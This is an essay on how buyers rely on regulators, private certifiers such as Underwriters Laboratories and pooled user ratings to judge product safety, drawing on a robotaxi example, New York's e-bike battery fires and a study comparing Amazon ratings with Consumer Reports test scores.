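# Who judges whether a complex product is safe: regulators, certifiers and shared public knowledge

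## Why buyers rely on others to judge safety, and the two main ways of doing it

Judging a product's safety means estimating how likely it is to hurt someone and deciding whether that likelihood is acceptable. Buyers can often do this for simple products, since anyone can see whether an axe head is loose, but hardly any can do it for a medicine, an airliner or a self-driving car. They rely instead on the judgement of a government agency, a private testing laboratory, a doctor, or the many strangers who have used the product and reported what happened.

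Economists, philosophers and lawyers have long argued about which of the two approaches deserves trust. Some favour specialists, who are trained to study a product in depth and, if they work for a government, may have the power to demand the maker's data. Others favour knowledge that builds up from many separate users, sellers and testers, each of whom knows only part of it. Each approach has worked well for some products and badly for others.

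### A passenger and a robotaxi

Suppose a woman in Los Angeles is deciding whether to ride home in a robotaxi. A robotaxi is a hired car with an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, without human supervision. She wants to know whether it is safer than the human driver she would otherwise hire.

To work this out herself, she would have to understand how the system detects a cyclist at night, how often it fails, and how the company tests a software update before sending it to the fleet. That takes years of training in engineering and statistics. Even with that training, she would lack the information she needs, because the company holds the software, the sensor recordings and most of the test results, and has commercial reasons to keep them private.

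She also has little to gain. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a badly made robotaxi injures its passenger once in 100,000 rides and a well-made one once in a million. If she rides twenty times a year, learning which kind she rides in could lower her yearly chance of injury by about 1 in 5,500. That might justify an evening's reading, but not an engineering degree. That knowledge would be worth a great deal to all the city's passengers together, but she has no practical way to charge them for it.

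So people form their opinions by other means, mostly without having tried the product. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, only 5% of whom had recently used a driverless ride service. Most respondents doubted that such services are safe. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Ardary's *Poll* (2026) reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies, which is sensible if they know they cannot check the vehicles themselves.

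### Experience goods and credence goods

Taking the ride would not answer the passenger's question either. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that a buyer can inspect before paying from *experience goods*, whose quality the buyer can judge only after using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using them.

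Economists also use the term in a narrower sense, for services where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Car repair is the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three problems. The mechanic may do too little, do more than the car needed, or do a small job and charge for a large one. A customer whose car runs again cannot tell whether the repair was excessive. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. The gap is consistent with patients who can judge the advice turning more of it down, though other differences between doctors' families and everyone else might explain some of it.

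A robotaxi ride has both kinds of quality. Comfort and punctuality are experience qualities, and one trip reveals a good deal about them. Safety is a credence quality, because the harm is rare. If a passenger starts out thinking the car is equally likely to be well made or badly made, 500 rides without injury should barely change her mind. At the invented injury rates used earlier, a badly made car would get her through those rides unharmed 99.5% of the time and a well-made one 99.95% of the time, so her confidence that the car is well made should rise from 50% to 50.1%. If she feels much safer than that, she is judging safety by how smooth the ride is.

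Pooling many passengers' experience can show a difference in safety that no single passenger could detect from their own rides. Over ten million rides, the badly made car would injure about 100 passengers and the well-made car about 10, so anyone who saw the totals could tell them apart. This requires somebody to count the injuries honestly and also count the rides. Robotaxi crash figures are an attempt at such a count.

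Societies have found partial remedies for the problem of credence goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention warranties, the doctor's oath, the separation of doctors from pharmacies (so that whoever prescribes a drug earns nothing from selling it) and the fixed charge at the start of a taxi fare, which gives the driver a reason to seek new passengers instead of taking a detour. In their model, the market can even remove fraud under certain conditions. One condition is that either the customer can verify which service the seller performed or the law makes the seller liable for an inadequate one. Liability works well when a repaired car still will not start, since the customer notices at once, but less well when a danger shows up years later or looks like bad luck.

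### Relying on people whose reasons one cannot check

Philosophers call the passenger's position *epistemic dependence*, which means holding a belief on the strength of another person's evidence that one has not seen or could not assess. The term comes from *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985). Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his carburettor needed rebuilding. He thought such beliefs were not irrational. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, even if the layperson could not understand the expert's reasons when they were explained.

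Hardwig argued that it is sometimes rational, not merely excusable, to depend on others instead of thinking for oneself. Someone who insisted on checking everything would have time to check each thing only crudely, and would end up with worse beliefs than someone who deferred. A passenger who spends a weekend reading about laser sensors and then trusts her own verdict over that of people who have studied them for a decade becomes more independent but probably less accurate.

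Hardwig held that a layperson's reasons for believing an expert's claim are evidence only that the expert knows what he is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues against that thesis. The dispute matters less to a passenger than a difficulty Hardwig admitted, that of knowing who the experts are. She can ask other experts to rank them, as a patient asks a family doctor about cardiologists, but then she relies on those other experts, whose judgment she can't check for herself either.

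### Goldman's question: which expert?

The difficulty is greatest when experts disagree. Suppose the company's chief safety engineer says the robotaxi is safer than a human driver, and a professor of engineering replies that the company has not shown this. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can, without becoming an expert, have good reason to trust one expert more than another. He examined five kinds of evidence a novice might use and found problems with each.

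She can listen to their arguments, but most of what the two say will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether it is true. She may still notice that the professor answers every point the engineer makes while the engineer leaves the professor's points unanswered. Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of greater expertise, but it is a weak one, because a well-coached witness also answers quickly and smoothly.

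A buyer choosing between experts can look at their credentials, or at what authorities on the subject think of them. Goldman treats a degree or an accreditation as a form of agreement, because the certifying body has concluded that the candidate shares the methods and beliefs it considers fundamental. Credentials are therefore reassuring only if the field is sound, since people can earn a degree in a mistaken field by sharing its mistakes.

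Interests are easier for an outsider to see. The company pays the engineer, and a rival firm may be paying the professor. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But both sides often have something at stake, and if a whole profession shares a bias, an outsider has no unbiased member to compare the others with.

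Goldman thought past track records might be the novice's best evidence. A claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anyone can check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. A person who keeps getting such things right must know something, and a novice can see this without learning astronomy. The same goes for a mechanic whose repaired cars run. Yet Goldman conceded that novices only occasionally have access to the records they need. Product safety adds a further obstacle, as the 500 quiet rides illustrate, because when harm is rare it takes a long time to distinguish a good record from a lucky one.

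The remaining option is to side with the larger number of experts. Goldman objects that if nine experts agree with the professor and two with the engineer, the nine may not have formed their opinions independently. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice has learned the guru's opinion, she learns nothing more by asking his followers, however many there are.

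He put this in terms of probability. Let H be the claim that the car is safe, and let X and Y be two experts who both assert it. The weight of their joint testimony is the ratio

P(X asserts H | H) × P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H)

divided by

P(X asserts H | not H) × P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and not H).

When expert Y agrees with expert X, Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. It adds nothing if Y always copies X, or if Y copies X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right. Suppose each expert asserts a claim 60% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Hearing one expert assert it should move a listener from even odds to 60% confidence in the claim. A second expert who reached the same view independently should raise her confidence to 69%, while one who copied the first should leave it at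 60%.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, though he agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and proposes giving up the problem altogether. Goldman's own view was in between, and he called his outlook "decidedly mixed".

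### When many judgements are better than one

Sometimes, though, asking many people helps a great deal. Suppose 101 people each judge which of two robotaxis is safer, and the majority decides. Each person is right 60% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

On average 60.6 of the 101 will be right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average and happens about 2% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 98% of the time. Accuracy rises gradually with the size of the group. A majority of three such people is right 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 75% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem,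 in 1785.

If all 101 voters take their answer from one newspaper column whose author is right 60% of the time, their vote will be unanimous and have a 60% chance of being right.

Even partial copying can make the majority much less accurate. If only 21 of the 101 copy the columnist and the other 80 judge independently, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to about 71%, because the 21 vote as a block and, when they are wrong, the independent voters usually lack a large enough margin to outvote them. If 51 copy, they form a majority, and the other 50 votes cannot change the result.

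The example assumes that the question has a true answer, that everyone answers honestly, and that each person does better than chance. The last assumption is a strong one. If each person is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding more people makes the result worse. It is reasonable to suppose that most users are right more often than not about an experience quality such as comfort, but there may be no reason to suppose this about a credence quality. This is one reason to ask what the people who gave star ratings were able to notice.

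The arithmetic also applies to experts. A committee of twelve engineers who all read the same test report, written by the manufacturer, counts as only one independent opinion. A specialist who is right 90% of the time does worse than the 101 independent amateurs but far better than the 101 readers of the column. A person who sees only the tally can't tell whether a crowd or a specialist is the better guide, because that depends on how people formed their opinions.

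### Hayek's case for dispersed knowledge

In the jury example, everyone answers the same question. The economist Friedrich Hayek was concerned with the fact that people know different things. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central economic planning, writing that the facts a planner would need exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people. This is *dispersed knowledge*: facts that many people each hold in part and no single person or organization holds in full.

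Much of the knowledge Hayek described is ordinary. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows what is available this week. Hayek called this knowledge "of the particular circumstances of time and place", and he thought it could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians lump together things whose differences may matter to the decision. Decisions that depend on such knowledge therefore have to be left to what he called "the man on the spot".

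Hayek argues that the man on the spot still needs to know something about the rest of the world, and that he learns it from prices. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises. Users of tin then economise and producers of substitutes expand. Hardly any of them know why the price rose, and nobody has to gather the facts in one place.

Hayek's essay is about allocating resources, so applying its argument to product safety takes some care, but part of it applies well. An electrician notices that a certain plug scorches when people use it with an old socket. A nurse learns that a pump jams if the tube bends, and a mechanic sees the same bracket crack in car after car. No laboratory set out to test for these problems. They come to light because many people use the products in circumstances the designers did not foresee. People also differ in how much risk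 they will accept for a given benefit, and each person knows their own tolerance better than any official does.

The part about prices applies less well to safety. Sunstein (2021), in *Hayekian behavioral economics*, observes that demand for a product and its price both fall when new information shows that it does not always work. That is true, but somebody has to produce the information. The price of tin responds to scarcity because users of tin inevitably notice when they have less of it. Users of a medicine that slightly raises the risk of a heart attack may notice nothing, in which case its price will not reflect the risk.

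### The case for expert agencies

Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though he added that this shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. This is a large concession for complex products, because much of what people want to know about a drug or a flight-control system is scientific knowledge.

An agency can also overcome the obstacles that stopped the passenger. It can employ people who already have the training, and legislators can give it the power to demand the company's data. Because it does the work once on behalf of everybody, an inquiry that no single passenger would find worthwhile costs little per person. A central agency can also compare risks across products. The American judge Stephen Breyer complained in his academic writing that scattered regulators spend fortunes removing the last trace of one risk while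 ignoring larger ones elsewhere, and treat similar dangers differently for no good reason. He wanted a central body of specialists to rank risks and set priorities, which users can't do because each of them sees only one product on one day.

Agencies have a characteristic weakness too: the feedback they get is slow and faint. A diner who dislikes a restaurant goes elsewhere, and the owner notices the empty tables. *Cass Sunstein on Regulatory Analysis and the Knowledge Problem*, a commentary that takes Hayek's side, points out that people who dislike the service at a government office have far fewer options, and asks how an agency can learn from so few signals.

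### Attempts to combine the two

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, has tried more than once to reconcile the two positions. *Cass Sunstein on Regulatory Analysis and the Knowledge Problem* discusses a paper in which he accepts that regulators lack dispersed knowledge and proposes three ways for them to get more of it: invite public comment on draft rules, review the rules' effects later, and run experiments, preferably randomised. He rejects, at least for regulation, Hayek's claim that statistics cannot capture local circumstances, calling it "a mystification". The commentary argues that these remedies correct regulators from outside and leave their daily work unchanged.

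Public comment also has weaknesses. *Beyond APA Section 553* (Lee, 2023) describes the American procedure, in which an agency must publish a proposed rule and consider the comments it receives. The procedure was meant to collect scattered information, but nothing limits how much people can submit. A company with much at stake can overwhelm an agency with technical detail that only well-funded insiders have the means to answer. Lee adds that some of the relevant information doesn't exist when the agency writes the rule, because it depends on how people will respond. He would treat a rule as a reasonable first step and include provisions for changing it as evidence comes in.

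Sunstein's 2021 essay starts instead with the choosers. Sunstein argues that officials who suspect consumers are making a mistake should find out what people choose when they are well informed, when they choose actively instead of accepting a default, when irrelevant differences in presentation do not sway them, when they are free of biases such as excessive optimism, and when they attend to everything that matters, rather than simply substitute their own judgement. Sunstein's example is fuel economy standards for cars. The Swiss figures on surgery show how the method might work for safety, with doctors' families as the informed choosers. The method is harder to apply to robotaxis, because the people who know most about the cars mostly work for the companies that run them.

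Adrian Vermeule, also a legal scholar at Harvard, favours government more strongly. He thinks Hayek compared a market rich in information with an imaginary planner who has almost none. Real agencies can build in local knowledge. For example, the American commission that advises on childhood vaccines has seats for health experts, lawyers and members of the public, including two parents of children injured by a vaccine. Markets also have an information problem. If prices quickly spread whatever anyone discovers, nobody profits from paying to discover it, so too few people try. Vermeule therefore supports a broad regulatory state with a central office to coordinate it.

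His point about discovery is the same as the passenger's problem. It is a good argument for having someone pay for safety research, but it does not show that an agency must do so. A consumer magazine or an insurer may also pay for tests if it can earn enough from the results.

### Who judges, and whether the judgement binds

In much of their dispute, the two camps treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether a few specialists or many users, sellers and testers judge a product's safety. The second is whether their judgement is binding. A binding judgement keeps a product off the market or removes it, while a non-binding one gives people information and leaves the choice to them.

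Whether a judgement is binding is a separate question from whether experts or ordinary users make it. People who argue for experts often have in mind an authority that can forbid a product, such as a drug regulator, while their opponents often have in mind users who swap information freely, as in online reviews. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing laboratory whose safety mark appears on many electrical goods in the United States, employs specialists, but its verdict has no legal force of its own. Judgements by large numbers of ordinary people can also be binding, as when an online marketplace automatically removes any seller whose average rating falls below a cutoff.

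Hayek's argument bears on both questions, which may be why people so easily treat them as one. It gives a reason to listen to many people when assessing a product, and a separate reason to leave the decision to the individual, who knows her own circumstances. It is possible to accept either reason without the other. For example, an agency might ban a device based on reports from thousands of hospitals, or it might rely entirely on its own scientists but only publish a score and leave the decision to buyers.

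Whether a safety judgement is binding matters most when it is wrong. A wrong judgement can be a *false approval*, which lets an unsafe product through, or a *false rejection*, which keeps out or delays a product that would have done good. When a testing laboratory wrongly refuses its mark, the maker loses sales, but a buyer who disagrees can usually still find the product. Under *pre-market approval*, nobody may sell or use a product until an authority has approved it, so a wrong refusal keeps the product from everyone.

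Stricter standards reduce false approvals but increase false rejections. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes time to gather, and under pre-market approval people go without the product in the meantime. False approvals are also more visible, because their victims can be identified and sometimes sue. When a medicine that would have saved lives is rejected, patients die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them it would have saved. Officials therefore have a reason to lean towards refusal, and manufacturers have a reason to complain about it, because they earn nothing from a product they cannot sell.

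The public can make a false rejection, turning down a safe product, without a regulator's involvement. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people's mistaken belief that they drive better than average is slowing the adoption of self-driving vehicles that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. If the vehicles are as safe as he believes, people who decline to ride in them are making this error.

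The reasoning so far applies only to people who chose the risk they take, but products often also endanger people who neither bought nor chose them. This is called *bystander risk*. The Los Angeles passenger can weigh a robotaxi's record and decide to accept the odds, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it made no such decision, and customer reviews won't include his experience. Publishing information for buyers helps him only as far as buyers care about him.

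Sunstein quotes Hayek as allowing that prices stop working properly when an owner does not have to pay for damage to others, such as the smoke and noise of factories, and that some form of regulation must then take their place. Hayek also thought that bans on poisonous substances were compatible with a competitive economy, provided that their benefits exceeded their costs. Risk to bystanders is therefore a reason, on grounds that even Hayek accepted, for binding rules or for making the operator pay for the harm. It does not settle who should judge whether the car is dangerous. The man on the crossing needs somebody with the authority to stop the car, and that authority may do well to listen to many other pedestrians.

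## Electrical goods: a private safety mark that became law for some batteries

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private testing organisation, began as a service to fire insurers. In 1893 about 160,000 electric bulbs lit the grounds of the Chicago World's Fair, and nobody could tell the insurers how dangerous the wiring was. The encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* recounts that the insurers turned to William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector. He had modest support from two regional insurers' organisations and $350 worth of equipment. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station and ran its first test on 24 March 1894.

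Insurers were well placed to pay for this work. An insurer that covers a million homes has the kind of pooled record that a single robotaxi passenger lacks, and it has a financial reason to learn from that record because it pays for the damage.

### How a product gets the mark

UL's mark is an example of *third-party certification*, a statement by a body other than the maker or buyer that a product meets a stated standard. Certification starts with the standard, which UL publishes so that makers know what to meet. UL Research Institutes' *129 Years* dates the first one to 1903, for tin-clad fire doors, and counts more than 1,700 since. A standard for an electric heater might specify how hot the casing may get and what must happen if the thermostat sticks.

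The maker then pays UL to test samples. Engineers take the product apart, check its components and try to make it fail, for instance by overloading it or blocking its vents. If it passes, UL writes a detailed description of the design, and the maker may print the mark on units that match it. UL's inspectors visit the factory from time to time, usually without warning, and compare the goods with the description. If the maker has switched to thinner wire, for example, UL can withdraw the right to use the mark.

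The factory visits matter because a good sample shows only that the maker can build a safe heater. Even so, the mark covers only what UL examined. A battery pack assembled from certified cells is not itself certified, because the charge-control circuit and the wiring between the cells can also start a fire.

No general American law requires a household appliance to carry the mark, but insurers ask about it, and large retailers often refuse to stock electrical goods without it. The National Electrical Code, a model code that most states have adopted in some form, requires certified equipment for many uses, and a local inspector can reject wiring that contains uncertified parts. Federal workplace rules also require most electrical equipment to be certified by a government-approved laboratory such as UL. A company may legally decline to have its circuit breakers certified, but it would have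 few customers.

### Klein's argument that reputation keeps certifiers honest

Daniel Klein, an economist at George Mason University, sees arrangements like this as a market in trust. In an article for the economics website Econlib, he argues that buyers want assurance of quality as well as quality itself, so makers can profit by providing that assurance. He uses "knower" for anyone with knowledge about a product that the buyer values but lacks. Buyers pay some knowers directly, as readers of the magazine *Consumer Reports* do, and makers pay others, as electronics firms pay UL and kosher food producers pay the Orthodox Union. Klein says these knowers rent out their reputations and have a strong incentive to do so responsibly, because a careless one may lose its business to a rival.

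UL has rivals, some of which certify products to UL's own standards. But a careless certifier will lose business to rivals only if somebody notices the carelessness, which is difficult when harm is rare. Even then, it may keep its business. Klein's examples of knowers include Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which gave top ratings to American mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Investors noticed, yet the two firms still dominate their industry. Makers who pay for certification may also prefer a lenient certifier. The argument is more convincing for UL because insurers lose money when a certified product burns, so they have reason to complain if the mark becomes unreliable.

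Klein contrasts two legal principles. Under "allow-and-respond", people may sell what they like, and courts step in when a product injures someone or a seller commits fraud. Under "banned-until-permitted", a seller must wait for approval. He prefers the first because the second takes away choices, and he thinks most of those choices would have satisfied the buyer.

### A forum dispute about fuses

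Participants in an online forum argued over the same point while discussing American drug regulation. One offered UL as a model. Because the mark is voluntary, he reasoned, a slow laboratory cannot delay an invention, and a small company can sell a few units of a product it is still developing. He wanted a drug regulator that would tell people what it knew about a drug but could not stop them from taking it.

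Another participant answered that anyone can buy fuses on Amazon that have good reviews but do not work. A fuse is a thin conductor that melts and cuts the current when a circuit is overloaded. One that carries current normally but fails to melt seems fine until there is an overload, so an honest buyer may give it five stars.

The defender of UL replied that careful buyers could choose a brand with a reputation to lose, such as Siemens. His critic said that a buyer might order a Siemens product and receive a counterfeit. Another commenter had heard second-hand that Amazon's warehouses put identical-looking goods from different sellers in one bin, so a customer who ordered from Amazon itself could receive another seller's fake. The commenter did not know whether Amazon still did this. When someone suggested buying UL-listed fuses, the reply was that a dishonest seller can print a fake label.

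I think the critics made the stronger case in this exchange on fuses, though they did not show that a regulator must approve every fuse before sale.

Each successive defence of the voluntary mark depended on buyers being more careful. A fake label can fool even the most careful of them, and UL needs courts and customs officers to act against counterfeiters. One participant recalled a similar criticism of private remedies in general, that the supposed alternatives to government all seemed to include some government action.

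### Battery fires in New York City

Electric bicycles were a harder test of the voluntary mark. New York State legalised them in 2020, and food-delivery workers bought them in large numbers during the pandemic. Their lithium-ion batteries store a lot of energy in a small space. If a cell overheats because of damage, overcharging or a defect, it can set off thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce it and the pack burns or explodes.

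Certified batteries existed, but many riders bought cheaper, uncertified ones. Robert Tucker, then the fire commissioner, told the city council that the lower price attracted buyers (citymeetings.nyc, *FDNY's efforts to combat e-bike fires and lithium-ion battery issues*, 2025). Delivery workers also need spare batteries to keep riding all day, and New York Daily News (2025) reports that many bought a supply of knock-offs.

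The New York City Fire Department (FDNY) began counting battery fires in 2020. WNYC's *As battery fires increase, NYC Council looks for ways* (2022) put the count at 188 by mid-November 2022, more than four times the total for all of 2020. The table draws on reports by the trade news site FireRescue1, an FDNY announcement (2025), figures from Wuthmann's *FDNY data shows lithium-ion battery fires on track to surpass last year's* (2026), and an interview with fire officials in Hanssen, Webb and Shwe's *FDNY grapples with lithium-ion danger, EMS shortages and a building collapse* (2026). "Structural" fires are those in homes, businesses and other buildings.

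| Year | Battery fires | Structural fires | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 104 (residential buildings only) | 104 | 4 | FireRescue1 |
| 2022 | 220 | no figure | 6 | FireRescue1 |
| 2023 | 268 | 178 | 18 | FDNY |
| 2024 | 277 | 144 | 6 | FDNY |
| 2025 | 292 | no full-year figure | 1 | Wuthmann |
| 2026, to about 20 November | 423 | 161 | 9 (probably 15) | Hanssen and colleagues |

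The official figure of nine deaths for 2026 is probably too low. *'Everyone Should Be Furious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports five deaths by mid-October. An e-bike fire in the Bronx then killed four members of one family, and a house fire in Sunset Park, Brooklyn, killed six people on 5 November. BKReader's *NYC Council Seeks Answers as Lithium-Ion Battery Fires Increase* reports that investigators blamed a lithium-ion battery for the Brooklyn fire too. That makes fifteen deaths, so the official figure seems to leave out Sunset Park.

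### Local Law 39

In March 2023 the city made the private standards compulsory. New York City Council's *Local Law 39 of 2023* (2023) forbids anyone to sell, lease or rent out an e-bike, an electric scooter or a battery for either unless an accredited laboratory has certified it. An e-bike's electrical system must meet the UL 2849 standard, a scooter's must meet UL 2272, and a separate battery must meet UL 2271. Private specialists still judge the products, but the laboratory need not be UL. DCWP's *Inspection Checklist Micromobility Devices And Batteries*, from the city's consumer protection department, lists the laboratories known to do this testing.

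The law took effect in September 2023. Sellers faced no fine for a first violation and at most $1,000 for a repeat within two years. The law covered only the supply of batteries, so a rider who already owned an uncertified pack could keep charging it at home.

Inspectors found it easier to enforce the law against local shops than against online retailers. *Mayor Adams, Speaker Adams Announce New Enforcement Powers* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2024) reports more than 275 violations against shops in roughly the law's first year, but just over 25 against online retailers, plus 40 cease-and-desist letters to online retailers. New laws in 2024 raised the maximum penalty to $2,000 per type of device, allowed the city to close shops that repeatedly broke the rules, and required online sellers to show certification details on their product pages.

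Uncertified batteries were still on sale. Inspectors visited more than 200 shops in August and September 2026 and found 136 violations, though some were for bikes that were too fast, according to FireRescue1's *NYC e-bike shop sweep finds 136 violations amid deadly battery fires* (2026). After that autumn's fires, a council member proposed letting the city close a shop after two violations in two years instead of three in three years, as Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Bill would make it easier for officials to close NYC shops* (2026) reports.

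### Did the law reduce the fires?

Deaths fell from 18 in 2023 to one in 2025, and the fire department credited its inspections and a safety campaign that included $1 million of advertising. But the number of fires rose every year. If certified batteries had been replacing dangerous ones quickly, fires should have fallen too, unless the number of e-bikes was growing fast enough to offset the improvement. The yearly totals are not enough to tell which happened, because they omit how many batteries were in use and how many of the burnt ones were certified.

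The location of the fires did change between 2023 and 2024, with structural fires falling by 34 and outdoor fires rising by 43. This is what one would expect if people followed the advice to keep batteries outside, and the shift would have saved lives even if the batteries were no safer.

The death figures also depend heavily on a few deadly fires. There were about 10 deaths per 100 structural fires in 2023, 4 in 2024 and, with Sunset Park included, 9 in 2026. Two fires account for ten of the fifteen deaths in 2026. Four people died in 2023 in a single fire at a bike repair shop that had stayed open after inspectors cited it. The fall to one death and the later rise are therefore weaker evidence of success and failure, respectively, than they look.

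The rise in fires in 2026 is too large to dismiss in this way. By late November the city had recorded 167 more fires than by the same point in 2025, but only 12 of the additional fires were structural. Daniel Flynn, the department's first deputy commissioner, attributed much of the increase to better reporting and to people throwing batteries in the rubbish. Lebowitz found that 87 fires had started in garbage trucks by mid-October. Two entrepreneurs she interviewed blamed the lack of a plan for old batteries and the number of packs reaching the end of their lives. Both men sell or are developing products meant to prevent battery fires, so they have a commercial interest in this explanation, but it fits the growth in outdoor fires.

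If they are right, many of the packs now failing may have been on sale before the law took effect, and a ban on sales cannot remove those. The city ran a trade-in programme for old batteries in 2025, but it ended after a year, according to The Riverdale Press' *Sanchez and city council hold hearing on lithium ion-battery safety* (2026). Komanoff (2026), in *GET OUT*, argues that repeated crackdowns have changed little and that the city should confiscate substandard batteries and fund this with a surcharge.

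### Why the mark worked for kettles and not for these batteries

The companies that make, sell and insure a kettle would usually lose money if it caught fire. The maker has a brand and assets at risk, and the shop could be sued. A rider who orders a cheap battery online may be buying from a foreign seller that has no American assets and can reopen under another name after a fire. A victim may find nobody worth suing, and no company in that supply chain has much reason to pay for certification.

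Klein expected online middlemen such as Amazon to solve such problems. But in August 2026 New York ordered 42 online retailers, including Amazon, Best Buy, Target and Walmart, to stop selling illegal e-bikes and scooters (Kim, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani cracks down on online vendors of illegal e-bikes*). Those orders mainly concerned speed and weight, so they provide little evidence about batteries in particular, but they show that a well-known middleman's reputation does not keep every illegal product off its site.

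Price adds to the problem because the rider pays for a safer battery, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose, using invented figures, that a certified battery costs $300 more, lasts two years and cuts the yearly chance of a fire from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If a fire would cost the rider the equivalent of $50,000, counting the danger to himself, the safer battery is worth only $90 to him. If it would cost his neighbours and landlord $500,000, the safer battery is worth $900 to them. A well-informed rider could therefore sensibly choose the cheaper battery even though the building as a whole would be better off with the certified one.

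Kettle fires also spread to neighbours, but the kettle's maker, retailer and insurers have reason to prevent them, whereas the neighbours of someone with a cheap battery depend mostly on that person's caution. The fire department now wants Congress to stop dangerous batteries at the border, where a city has no power. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission has also proposed making battery safety a national requirement. *Why Is the US Regulating E-Bike and Scooter Batteries?* (Hawkins, 2026) reports the commission's preliminary finding that compliance with UL's voluntary standards is patchy and that the standards miss some hazards.

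### Certifying without forbidding

Some economists and lawyers think the government should only inform buyers. Milton Friedman proposed in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that the state might certify doctors and plumbers but should let uncertified ones work. Klein would extend this to products. Law & Liberty's *Certification Instead of Regulation* describes a version in which goods that do not meet the official standard carry a prominent "Not Regulated" label. It credits this version to the political scientist Charles Murray.

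The article also argues that an agency that can forbid a product has little reason to keep its standards modest, since makers must comply whatever the cost. If certification is optional, makers will ignore a standard that costs more than it is worth to their customers, and buyers will learn to ignore the warning label. An agency that wants people to take its label seriously must therefore set standards close to what buyers want. The proposal would also avoid the false rejections described earlier, such as banning a safe new battery because the small firm that makes it cannot yet afford the tests.

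This scheme is attractive for products that mainly endanger the people who choose them. Klein wrote that he knew of no counterargument to Friedman's challenge, but New York's batteries are one. A "Not Regulated" label would inform the rider, who often already knows that the pack is cheap because it is less safe, but it would not protect the family upstairs. The incentive argument fails here too, because a standard based on what buyers will pay for does not account for the neighbours' $900. Landlords could use the label to ban uncertified packs from their buildings, but they would have to find out what tenants were charging at home.

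## Online reviews: what many users can and cannot detect

The well-reviewed fuses that did not work were one commenter's example, so they don't show how far buyers can trust star ratings in general. *Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared the average Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with their test scores in the magazine Consumer Reports. Several of the categories concern safety directly, including car seats, bike helmets, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors (University of Colorado Boulder, *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study*).

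The higher-rated of two products did better in the tests only 57% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

### Why so many ratings did little better than a coin

The study covered 344,157 ratings, according to The Fiscal Times, or about 270 per product. Hardly any reviewers have used two smoke alarms side by side, so each one reports whether a single product met their expectations. That is a different question from the jury's, which is why this many reviewers do much worse than the jury theorem might suggest.

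Many products also had too few ratings for the average to mean much. GeekWire's *Amazon reviews basically worthless, study finds* reports that the link between average ratings and test scores was slightly stronger for products with more ratings. But more ratings cannot remove errors that reviewers share. Expensive products and premium brands had higher ratings than their test scores warranted, so a famous name seems to raise many reviewers' ratings. ConsumerAffairs' *Star ratings may be fooling shoppers, a new study finds* describes newer research in which higher prices lowered ratings, because people who paid more expected more. Both effects may be real for different goods, and either would mean that star ratings partly reflect price.

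A product that lasts should keep more of its value, but the researchers found that star ratings did not predict resale prices.

The study drew several critical commentaries. Itamar Simonson, in *Imperfect Progress*, thought its conclusions were overstated. He argued that reviews often greatly improve people's estimates of quality, that shoppers decide for themselves how to combine reviews with other information, and that only a small minority consults Consumer Reports. In their reply, *Star wars* (2016), de Langhe and colleagues understood him to be asking whether objective performance matters, and answered that it does. They accepted another critic's point that their study covered only a small part of what consumers experience.

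Simonson's challenge is persuasive for products like novels and headphones, whose quality is mostly a matter of how much the buyer enjoys them, but much less so for a smoke alarm, which has to sound in a fire. His point about how people use reviews is harder to dismiss. The researchers found that shoppers relied heavily on the average rating, even when few people had contributed to it. But a buyer who reads the written complaints learns things that the average doesn't show.

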